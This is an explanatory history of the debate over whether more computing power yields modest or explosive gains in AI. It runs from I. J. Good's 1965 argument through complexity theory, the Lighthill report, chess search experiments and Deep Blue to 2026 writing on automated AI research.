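# Does more computing power make AI modestly or explosively smarter? The debate from 1965 to 2026

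## The question and the two camps

The debate over an intelligence explosion is about what happens to machine intelligence as computing power grows. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965 for a process in which machines would design better machines, which would then design better ones still. Sceptics argue that each gain will be harder to achieve than the last, because many problems become unmanageable as they grow larger and because skill in one field carries over poorly to others.

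Suppose that the compute behind the best AI systems, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running them, rises a thousandfold. Limits proponents expect systems that are somewhat better, with a ceiling in each field that comes from the difficulty of the problems, from missing data or from the nature of the work. Strong-AI proponents expect general, superhuman machine intelligence whose improvements compound, so that the thousandfold rise is only the beginning. (The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for an unrelated claim about whether computers can have minds.)

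### Three questions that get run together

People who argue about this are often answering different questions. One is about direct returns, or how much a given measure of ability rises when compute rises by a given factor. Another is about feedback, or whether more able systems make the next improvement come sooner. A third is what ability achieves in the world, in medicines, factories or military power.

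*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they all wrote in a personal capacity. In the process the paper describes, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, whether or not humans still take part. The paper focuses on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

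They also list what might stop the loop. Discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone. Compute for experiments and data for training may run short. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest, and some steps, such as a three-month training run, simply take time.

A person can find the direct returns to compute unimpressive and still expect an explosion. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds only ten points on some scale of ability. A tenfold gain in software efficiency has the same effect (researchers multiply the two together and call the result "effective compute"), so it also adds ten points. Now suppose AI systems find those efficiency gains, and each generation finds the next one in half the time. If the first gain takes twelve months, the next ones take six, three, one and a half, and so on. Seven gains arrive in just under two years, where a steady pace would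 have produced two, even though each tenfold increase in compute still adds only ten points.

In theory the halving continues forever, and infinitely many gains arrive before the two years are up. Growth is called singular when its equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proved that step-by-step models of this kind produce singular growth only if the generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough. The gains can be constant or even dwindle slowly. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, so the halving would stop at some point. AI could still improve a good deal before then.

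The opposite combination, large returns to compute with no feedback, is just as coherent. Extra compute made chess programs far stronger than any human, but a stronger chess program doesn't help anyone build the next one.

Effects on the world can diverge from both. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an explosion, but they grant that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulatory approval all take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise treats progress in AI, a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" under separate headings. Slow drug trials are therefore no evidence against an explosion inside a data centre, where AI research could accelerate without bringing any cure closer.

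### Shapes of growth

"Modest" and "explosive" loosely describe the shapes of curves. The table shows the output of six simple rules as the input x doubles from 1 to 16.

| Shape | Rule | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 8 | x = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log₂ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Power law, exponent ½ | √x | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Linear | x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | x² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
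| Exponential | 2ˣ | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Faster than exponential | x! | 1 | 2 | 24 | 40,320 | about 21 trillion |

Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of the input adds the same amount to the output. Under a power law, each doubling multiplies the output by the same factor, about 1.4 when the exponent is one half and 4 when it is two. Exponential growth is much steeper, because each extra unit of input doubles the output. In the last row the multiplier itself keeps rising, so the output doubles, then triples, then quadruples. At x = 2 the steepest rule in the table gives the same output as the linear one, and someone who had seen the two curves only up to that point could not have told them apart.

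The shape of the curve depends on whether ability is plotted against compute or time. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, and compute grows exponentially over time, then ability rises in a straight line over time. Readers can correctly describe this as steady progress, or as a series of steps that each take ten times as much compute as the one before.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure output. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, on which a fixed gap in points means fixed odds of winning; a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that it is unclear which description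 is better. General measures of AI ability have the same problem, so a claim that returns are "diminishing" means little without a stated scale.

None of these curves goes on forever, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in literal infinity. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, would lose some unbalanced games and could not forecast chaotic systems far ahead. Silicon chips, the neural network design or gaps in the training data may impose lower limits sooner. Both camps accept that there is a limit, but they disagree about how far above human ability it lies and how fast AI could approach it.

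### Problem size, cost and faster computers

The limits camp takes its most precise concepts from computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Size, written n, is the number of items in the input, such as names to sort or cities to visit. A good sorting method takes roughly n times the logarithm of n steps, so a list twice as long takes a little more than twice as many steps. Finding the shortest round trip through n cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, gets harder much faster. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. Clever methods avoid checking every trip, but the best ones guaranteed to find the shortest still need roughly twice as many steps for each added city.

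Now give both kinds of problem a computer that is 1,000 times faster.

If the number of steps grows as n², a machine that can run 1,000 times as many steps can handle a problem about 32 times as large, since 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. Someone who could manage 100 items can now manage about 3,200. If the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, each extra item doubles the work, and 1,000 is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Someone who could manage 100 items can now manage about 110. Another thousandfold increase would raise that to about 120.

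These are two shapes from the table, inverted. If the computing power required grows as the square of the returns, then the returns grow as the square root of computing power, and if it grows exponentially, the returns grow logarithmically. Much of the case for limits relies on this conversion.

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the number of steps needed grows with the size of the problem, n. P contains the problems that some method solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution within such a limit, whether or not it can find one. Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions. "Is there a round trip shorter than 5,000 kilometres?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. An NP-hard problem, such as the travelling salesman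 problem, is at least as hard as everything in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. No known method is fast on all cases of any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved that no such method exists. Problems are called intractable if a computer can solve them in principle but large cases would take too much computation to be practical.

All of this describes the worst case, the most awkward input of a given size. The inputs that turn up in practice can be far easier. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a long reply to the limits camp, gives sorting as an example. Quicksort takes n² steps in its worst case, more than merge sort does, but is usually faster. More strikingly, researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, which would be infeasible if each added city doubled the work. But typical inputs aren't guaranteed to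 be easy, and an adversary who picks the inputs can choose the hardest ones. Knowing that a problem is NP-hard is therefore not enough to predict how hard AI will find it, because that also depends on whether the field presents typical cases or worst ones.

### Who holds what

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate between "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Their transformationalists include the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought a radical transformation inevitable, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought it likely. They attribute the dispute mostly to differing views of history and of how technology changes, and less to technical disagreement. Because they group people by their views on AI's effects on society, their camps don't match a division based on views about compute or feedback. Their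 explanation also fits the older debate better than that of 2026, much of which is about measurements.

Some prominent people hold the explosion view today. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Chan's co-authors, wrote in *Import AI 477* (2026) that he thinks it is evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". The singularity is Vinge's name for the point after which machine intelligence makes human affairs unrecognisable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that by 2030 they will be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

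On the limits side, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen described a "complexity brake", meaning that advances get harder as science understands more about intelligence. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that a growing body of work will stay beyond automation, because computers will never be able to solve some mathematical problems and intelligence is a huge collection of tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The futurist Ramez Naam once argued from complexity theory that the difficulty of designing better minds probably rises too steeply for a runaway increase in intelligence.

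Naam now holds a middle position, as do many of the doubters. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that narrow superintelligence already exists and expects progress that is "incredibly rapid" by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His essay appeared one day before the paper by Chan and colleagues. *Lossy self-improvement* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument: AI models become central to building their successors, but friction cancels the compounding because more agents and more compute bring more repetition and waste. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of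 it has become more expensive.

This middle position offers only limited reassurance. Ord notes that if self-improvement made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year. For related reasons, Smith doubts that the debate should focus on the explosion.

### What each side expects to see

Strong-AI proponents expect curves of AI ability to bend upward even if the supply of compute grows no faster than before, because better software will speed up progress. Limits proponents expect the curves to flatten, or to stay straight only as long as spending keeps multiplying. People in the middle expect a steep line, perhaps steeper than the old one, that doesn't keep getting steeper. A short stretch of curve won't settle the debate, because a feedback loop that looks weak now may strengthen later and a strong one may stall.

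The speed of AI research is a more direct test, measured by the interval between comparable advances. For strong-AI proponents to be right, that interval must keep shrinking as AI takes over the work. On the limits view, labour gets cheaper but the pace hardly changes, because waiting for experiments or compute becomes the new bottleneck. On the middle view, research can speed up, but the speed-up levels off. The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't distinguish these views, since it can approach 100 percent on any of them.

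The two camps also disagree about work that is not well specified, where no program can check the answer. Patel's case relies on the claim that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels, with clear tests of success and many overlooked combinations of known ideas. He expects mastery of AI research to lead quickly to mastery of everything else. A limits proponent would predict that AI will keep improving rapidly where a computer can check the answers, but will lag in management, laboratory biology and anything a person learns slowly on the job. Patel partly concedes this point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he says that models still lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

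In a conversation that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated during 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

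## 1965 to 1984: an explosion forecast, and the combinatorial obstacle

People have been predicting when superhuman AI will arrive for more than sixty years. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines able to design their own successors would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he wrote more cautiously that an "ultraintelligent" machine was more likely than not to appear before the end of the twentieth century. Neither machine appeared on time, but that doesn't refute his argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed.

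### Good's argument

Good had sketched the idea as early as 1959. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that people usually quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up only a few lines, which amount to this:

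1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. Some of these would be better than the machine that designed them, and could design still better ones in turn.
5. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

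Step 3 follows from the definition, but step 4 assumes that a better designer can always design a still better one. This is plausible for the first round, since a machine far cleverer than the people who built it could presumably improve on their work. Later rounds are less certain, because each machine starts from a better design, with the easy improvements already made. Even an endless series of improvements need not produce an explosion. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the second 150 and the third 175, with each gain half the one before, every machine designs a better one but none reaches 200. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who opened a later study of the subject with Good's paragraph, noted that many people have since disputed this.

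Good's explosion was also less extreme than the word suggests. In a note to the 1962 essay, he defined "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. That definition doesn't require infinite growth, or even growth that keeps accelerating.

Good was optimistic about the cost of going beyond human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. The closest he came to a reason was in the 1962 essay, where he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, with only about a million of them spent in human form. He concluded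 that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage.

The evolutionary argument supports a claim about geniuses better than one about ultraintelligence. It suggests that the range of human ability is narrow compared with the distance from lizards to people, so a little extra hardware might cover that range. It doesn't show how much ability is possible beyond Newton's or how much hardware it would require.

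Good estimated that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost 100 billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, and doubted that anyone would provide more than about 100 million pounds.

Good did consider that machines might have a ceiling. They might be useful only for retrieving information, translating languages and writing uninspired music. Or a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large to organise. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and offered simpler reasons why people aren't cleverer, such as the size of head a human body can carry. One of the book's associate editors was less sure, and added a note to the essay that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

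### Why search programs ran out of time

Many AI programs of the period worked by search. A theorem prover, for instance, started from axioms and applied rules of logic until it reached the statement it was meant to prove. Programmers call the number of options at each step the branching factor. If it is b, there are bᵈ different sequences of d steps.

Suppose the branching factor is 10 and the computer can check a million sequences a second. It can check all the ten-step sequences in just under three hours. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by ten, which is called the combinatorial explosion, so checking all the twenty-step sequences would take about three million years. A computer 1,000 times faster would still need about 3,000 years for them, and in three hours it could search to thirteen steps instead of ten.

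Reducing the number of options helps much more than extra speed. If the program could rule out seven of the ten options at each step, only 3²⁰ twenty-step sequences, about 3.5 billion, would remain, and the original computer would finish in an hour. Researchers therefore put much of their effort into heuristics, rules of thumb for which options to ignore. A heuristic that works everywhere would have defeated the combinatorial explosion in general, but one that works only in chemistry leaves the problem unsolved in other fields.

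### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding in the early 1970s, and asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, including Good. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

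Lighthill found that most people in the field were disappointed, and he singled out one general cause, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows explosively, so a method that works on a small store fails on a large one. He reported that the researchers most involved in theorem proving by then stressed that the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers.

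Lighthill cited speech recognition, where learning methods seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Terry Winograd's much-admired program at MIT could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table top in English, but it needed a large computer to keep up even a slow conversation, and Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent any extension to a much wider world. The programs that succeeded contained a great deal of detailed human knowledge about one kind of problem. He predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split into specialised branches, each attached to an industry or to psychology and neurobiology. Researchers had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he thought a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

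The report led British academics and the research council to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, and Britain's next attempt at a major programme began only in 1982.

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named artificial intelligence, answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. He granted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics. Lighthill saw the need to give programs detailed knowledge as a setback, but McCarthy considered finding ways to represent knowledge in a computer the main scientific problem. He thought that programs couldn't do much learning of their own until someone had made progress on it. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland had made a related complaint in the report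 itself, arguing that Lighthill had treated basic research on intelligence as a mere bridge between other subjects.

McCarthy was right that researchers had long known about the obstacle, but after twenty years they had not got past it. Lighthill's main observation, that the heuristics that worked best were specific to a field and supplied by people, still stood. McCarthy himself in effect called the field's success only moderate, since he rated its progress below that of many physical sciences. He had also bet £250 that a program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978. He lost the bet when Levy beat the best program that year, though Levy lost one game and drew another.

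Lighthill's pessimism about perception was less justified. He wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. The networks had learned from examples which features mattered, although nobody had found a way to search all the combinations.

### From a practical nuisance to a theorem

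Lighthill argued from experience and from counting combinations. At about the same time, two computer scientists were giving the worry a mathematical form.

Stephen Cook's 1971 paper, *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, dealt with formulas that join true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each statement makes the whole formula true. With n statements there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Cook proved that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. In 1972 Richard Karp extended the result to 21 problems, including scheduling jobs, packing a knapsack and finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete, meaning that they are both NP-hard and in NP.

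Before Cook and Karp, a programmer whose search ran out of time could hope that a cleverer program would avoid the combinatorial explosion. Their results made that hope look much more ambitious, because they showed that specialists in scheduling, packing, routing and logic had in effect all been looking for the same method, without success. This shared failure suggested that the difficulty lay in the problems themselves.

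But the theorems are about worst cases, and they apply to people as well. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle every case in the logic the early theorem provers used, which is richer than Cook's, yet mathematicians still prove theorems in it. McCarthy similarly thought that problem solving in general depends more on the problem than on the solver. His example was chess, which seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Intractability therefore gives no reason to think that machines must stop at the human level.

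### Raw power or knowledge

If blind search was hopeless, researchers could try to get far more computing power or program in guidance on where to search. Two people at Stanford took opposite sides on this choice, just over a year apart.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI was disappointing because its computers were about a million times too weak. He reached that figure in two ways. First, he estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second, such as edge detection, to images of a million pixels. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. He then allowed for shortcuts, which reduced the gap in vision to about 100,000. Second, he compared the information that 40 billion neurons could generate, each able to switch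 on or off a thousand times a second, with the PDP-10's maximum. That ratio is about 1.5 million.

Moravec expected the gap to close quickly. In 1976, a machine roughly as powerful as a PDP-10 cost 1,000 dollars to assemble, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. He forecast that computing would become 100 times cheaper over the next five years and another ten times cheaper over the five after that, which would bring the cost of human equivalence down to a million dollars by 1986.

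Moravec also had an answer to the combinatorial explosion. Finding the best design means searching a number of designs that grows exponentially with the number of parts. A designer who will accept less than the best can work in stages, building small assemblies and then combining them. With thirty parts and ten options for each, there are 10³⁰ complete designs. Building six assemblies of five parts each takes only 600,000 trials, plus some planning to fit them together. He thought evolution had worked this way, going from molecules to cells to organs, and that AI could too. Powerful computers would let researchers test crude methods, and the results would improve the computers' own software, which would speed up the next round. In this account, extra compute starts Good's loop before any machine is ultraintelligent.

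McCarthy (1976) replied within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"*, that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas then available, and that existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well. He also argued that, by Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 should need 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days, to process a single image as fully as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision in slow motion.

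This is a strong objection to the idea that researchers already had the right programs, which Moravec came close to claiming when he wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known. It is a weaker objection to his claim about experiments, because a researcher who waits two days for each image can't try thousands of variations and may never find the program that works. McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

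Edward Feigenbaum's knowledge principle holds that a program's competence comes mainly from what it knows about its field, and only secondarily from the power of its reasoning method. As he put it in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), "in the knowledge is the power". He and his colleagues had drawn the same lesson from people, whose expertise seems to transfer very little between specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

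His best evidence was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lighthill had praised it too. In one problem, DENDRAL's knowledge of mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments, would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. The team added data from a second instrument and a simple theory for interpreting it, which left only the correct structure. A computer a million times faster could have listed the candidates sooner, but it could not have identified the correct one without the extra data.

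Feigenbaum's group built other "expert systems" in the same way, by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. In a preliminary evaluation of MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, most of a panel of experts rated its decisions as good as their own in 90 percent of cases. PUFF diagnosed lung disease with 55 rules. On 150 new cases, it agreed with its expert about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. To make PUFF, the team kept MYCIN's reasoning method unchanged and replaced all its medical knowledge with rules about lungs.

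Moravec had predicted that general ability would follow from cheaper hardware, while Feigenbaum had predicted that expert performance would come one field at a time as people supplied the knowledge. For the next few years Feigenbaum's forecast did better. Companies adopted expert systems in the early 1980s, but the hardware Moravec had predicted wasn't built. A million PDP-10s would have executed about a trillion instructions a second. No computer reached a trillion arithmetic operations a second until Intel's ASCI Red did in December 1996, ten years later than Moravec had forecast and at around fifty times the price, and nobody had a program that would have made it intelligent. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s. He still held that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster hardware.

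Expert systems soon had their own problem, because their knowledge had to come from human experts. DENDRAL matched those experts only on the few families of molecules that chemists had given it specialist knowledge about, and Feigenbaum already called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck. Every new field required new interviews with experts, who often couldn't explain what they knew. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, his decades-long attempt to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked.

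Feigenbaum's laboratory had also tried letting a computer find the rules. Its program META-DENDRAL took measurements of known molecules, generated possible rules about how they break apart, and kept those that fitted the evidence. It discovered rules for one group of complex molecules that chemists had not fully worked out. Experts judged the rules excellent, and a major chemistry journal published them. People still had to define what a rule could look like, but within those limits the program used computing power to produce the knowledge that Feigenbaum thought mattered most.

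## 1977 to 2022: what more computing power bought in single domains

Moravec and McCarthy had no measurements to go on when they argued in 1976 about what a millionfold increase in computing power would achieve. Chess provided the first ones. Researchers who built chess programs could run as many games between them as they liked, vary only the amount of search, and score the results with the rating system for human players.

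### Belle and the value of looking one move further

If one player's Elo rating is x points above another's, the stronger should on average score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

The computer scientist Regan gives this form in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. A 200-point lead means a score of just under 76 percent, and a 400-point lead means about 91 percent. The formula also works in reverse, so the score in a match between two versions of a program gives the rating gap between them.

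Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. Thompson had Belle play against itself, with one copy searching one ply (a single move by either side) deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of this and later experiments. In the first, published in 1982, versions that searched 3 to 8 plies played 20-game matches. Each extra ply added 246 rating points on average, and the gain didn't shrink with depth. In 1983 Condon and Thompson published a larger experiment of 300 games, in which every version from 4 to 9 plies played every other. The average gain was 217 points per ply, with a hint that gains shrank from about the sixth ply.

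Regan estimates that searching one ply deeper takes about six times as much compute as the previous search, for a program that skips only the moves that cannot affect its decision. At that rate, Belle gained very roughly 280 to 315 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

There were too few games to tell whether the gain shrank with depth. If one version scores 15 out of 20, the formula gives it a rating lead of 191 points, but with the margin of error that Heinz uses, the true lead could be between about 40 and about 480. Heinz concluded that none of the early experiments had measured the gain per ply reliably, and that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

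He then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. The version that searched 7 plies was 169 points better than the one that searched 6. The gain fell with every further ply, and the 12-ply version was only 84 points better than the 11-ply one. After nearly 15,000 games, Heinz was 95 percent confident that the gains at 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those at 6 to 8.

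As the search grew, the deeper version kept losing about 11 percent of its games, but its wins fell from 56 to 36 percent and its draws rose from about 30 to 52 percent. One explanation is that chess leaves little room for further improvement. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Regan shows how that could limit ratings. If today's best program could draw even one game in ten against any opponent, no opponent could score more than 95 percent against it. Under the rating formula, no opponent could then be rated more than about 510 points higher, however much compute it had.

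In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and recorded how often an extra ply led it to choose a new move. The rate stayed at around 15 to 17 percent between 9 and 14 plies, even at depths where Fritz was gaining fewer extra points from deeper search.

The computation needed for each extra ply also varies from program to program, so a small gain per ply can still be a respectable gain for the computation added. If each ply multiplied Fritz's work by six, as in Belle's case, the last gain of 84 points would equal about 110 points per tenfold increase in compute. Regan describes later techniques that bring the multiplier below two. With a multiplier of two, the same gain would equal about 280 points per tenfold increase.

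### Deep Blue

In 1990 two teams used experiments of this kind to forecast how strong faster chess machines would become, and they reached opposite conclusions. Hans Berliner's team wrote that deeper search without more chess knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Feng-hsiung Hsu's team predicted that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies would produce a rating of 3400, far above any human's. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. A rough calculation by Ken Thompson in the early 1980s had suggested that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would compete for the world title.

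Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if someone made a chess machine like Belle a thousand times faster. The result was IBM's Deep Blue, which played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. The match was level after four games, but Kasparov had by then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone wasn't enough, so for the rematch he redesigned the chips to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible. The team could have made the system two to four times faster with more work on its software, but spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

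The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It normally looked about 12 plies ahead, and up to about 40 along lines where one side had few sensible replies. It beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5.

The match didn't fairly test either forecast, because Deep Blue searched less deeply than Hsu's team had assumed and used more chess knowledge than the machines Berliner's team had doubted. Thompson's rough guess held up best. Six games are also weak evidence of a machine's strength. Hsu calculated a rating of about 2875 from the result but warned against taking it too seriously. Regan used a stronger program to grade the moves, and rated Deep Blue's play at 2850, plus or minus 190 points, and Kasparov's at 2585, plus or minus 260. Kasparov's official rating was about 2815, so he may simply have played badly.

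Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chips did for each position. On that basis, Deep Blue did the equivalent of up to eight trillion instructions a second. Moravec had thought in 1976 that one trillion would be enough to match a human brain. The chess match supports his belief that hardware could make a crude method very strong, but all that power went into one game, and people had written the rules for evaluating positions.

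### Five fields and a factor of ten

To test whether chess was unusual, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared it with Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. (The first author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the builder of Belle.) For each field, they collected records of systems' performance and computing power, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power.

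| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation that tracks computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore drilling by BP | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

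The chess result is close to what the Deep Blue team had assumed when planning its hardware, about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. In every field, each equal improvement required multiplying computing power by the same factor, which is the logarithmic rule. In weather forecasting, for example, a model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. The average error in the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. On the fitted line, reducing the error by another degree would require a thousand times the computing power, even if the chaotic nature of weather didn't limit forecasts.

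The quality of the data varies by row. Few protein-folding researchers reported their computing power, so a search through about 200 papers yielded only five usable systems. Two of those were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which had new designs as well as more compute. The team planned to study four oil companies but dropped three, two for lack of data and one because its figures looked implausible.

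The BP estimate is also hard to take at face value. The company's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that would raise the success rate by more than 200 points. The estimate makes sense only together with a second one, that the success rate of drilling with a fixed amount of computing power fell by 14 points each year as the easy sites ran out. Because computing power rose over the same years, the two effects are difficult to separate with 33 data points.

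The same problem affects the whole study to some degree, because anything that improved steadily over the decades will track computing power, whether or not computing power caused the improvement. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have tested the effect directly. Before buying a faster computer, for example, forecasters can run the existing one for two hours on a forecast that is due in one and see how much the forecast improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they probably wouldn't have done if the machines didn't help. This is good evidence that computing power matters, but weaker evidence for the exact slopes.

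Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws and found very small exponents, from 0.02 for weather to 0.11 for drilling. Economists put the comparable figure for physical capital, such as buildings and machinery, at 0.25 to 0.4. The exponents for chess and Go mean very little because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change the exponent without changing any predicted result. The weather exponent is more informative because an error in degrees has a natural zero.

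Computing power had such large effects because it grew so fast. Over the periods studied, the amount used rose by 38 percent a year in chess and 95 percent a year in Go, while the price of each operation fell. Thompson and colleagues warn that if chips stop getting cheaper, each further step in these fields will cost several times as much as the last.

### The part that better algorithms played

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gave better programming more credit than the figure of 88 percent for chess seems to allow. She looked at game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial planning, machine learning and the true-or-false formulas that Cook had studied. For tasks in these areas, she found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades,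 and the noisy data were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that gain. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, again with roughly half from hardware.

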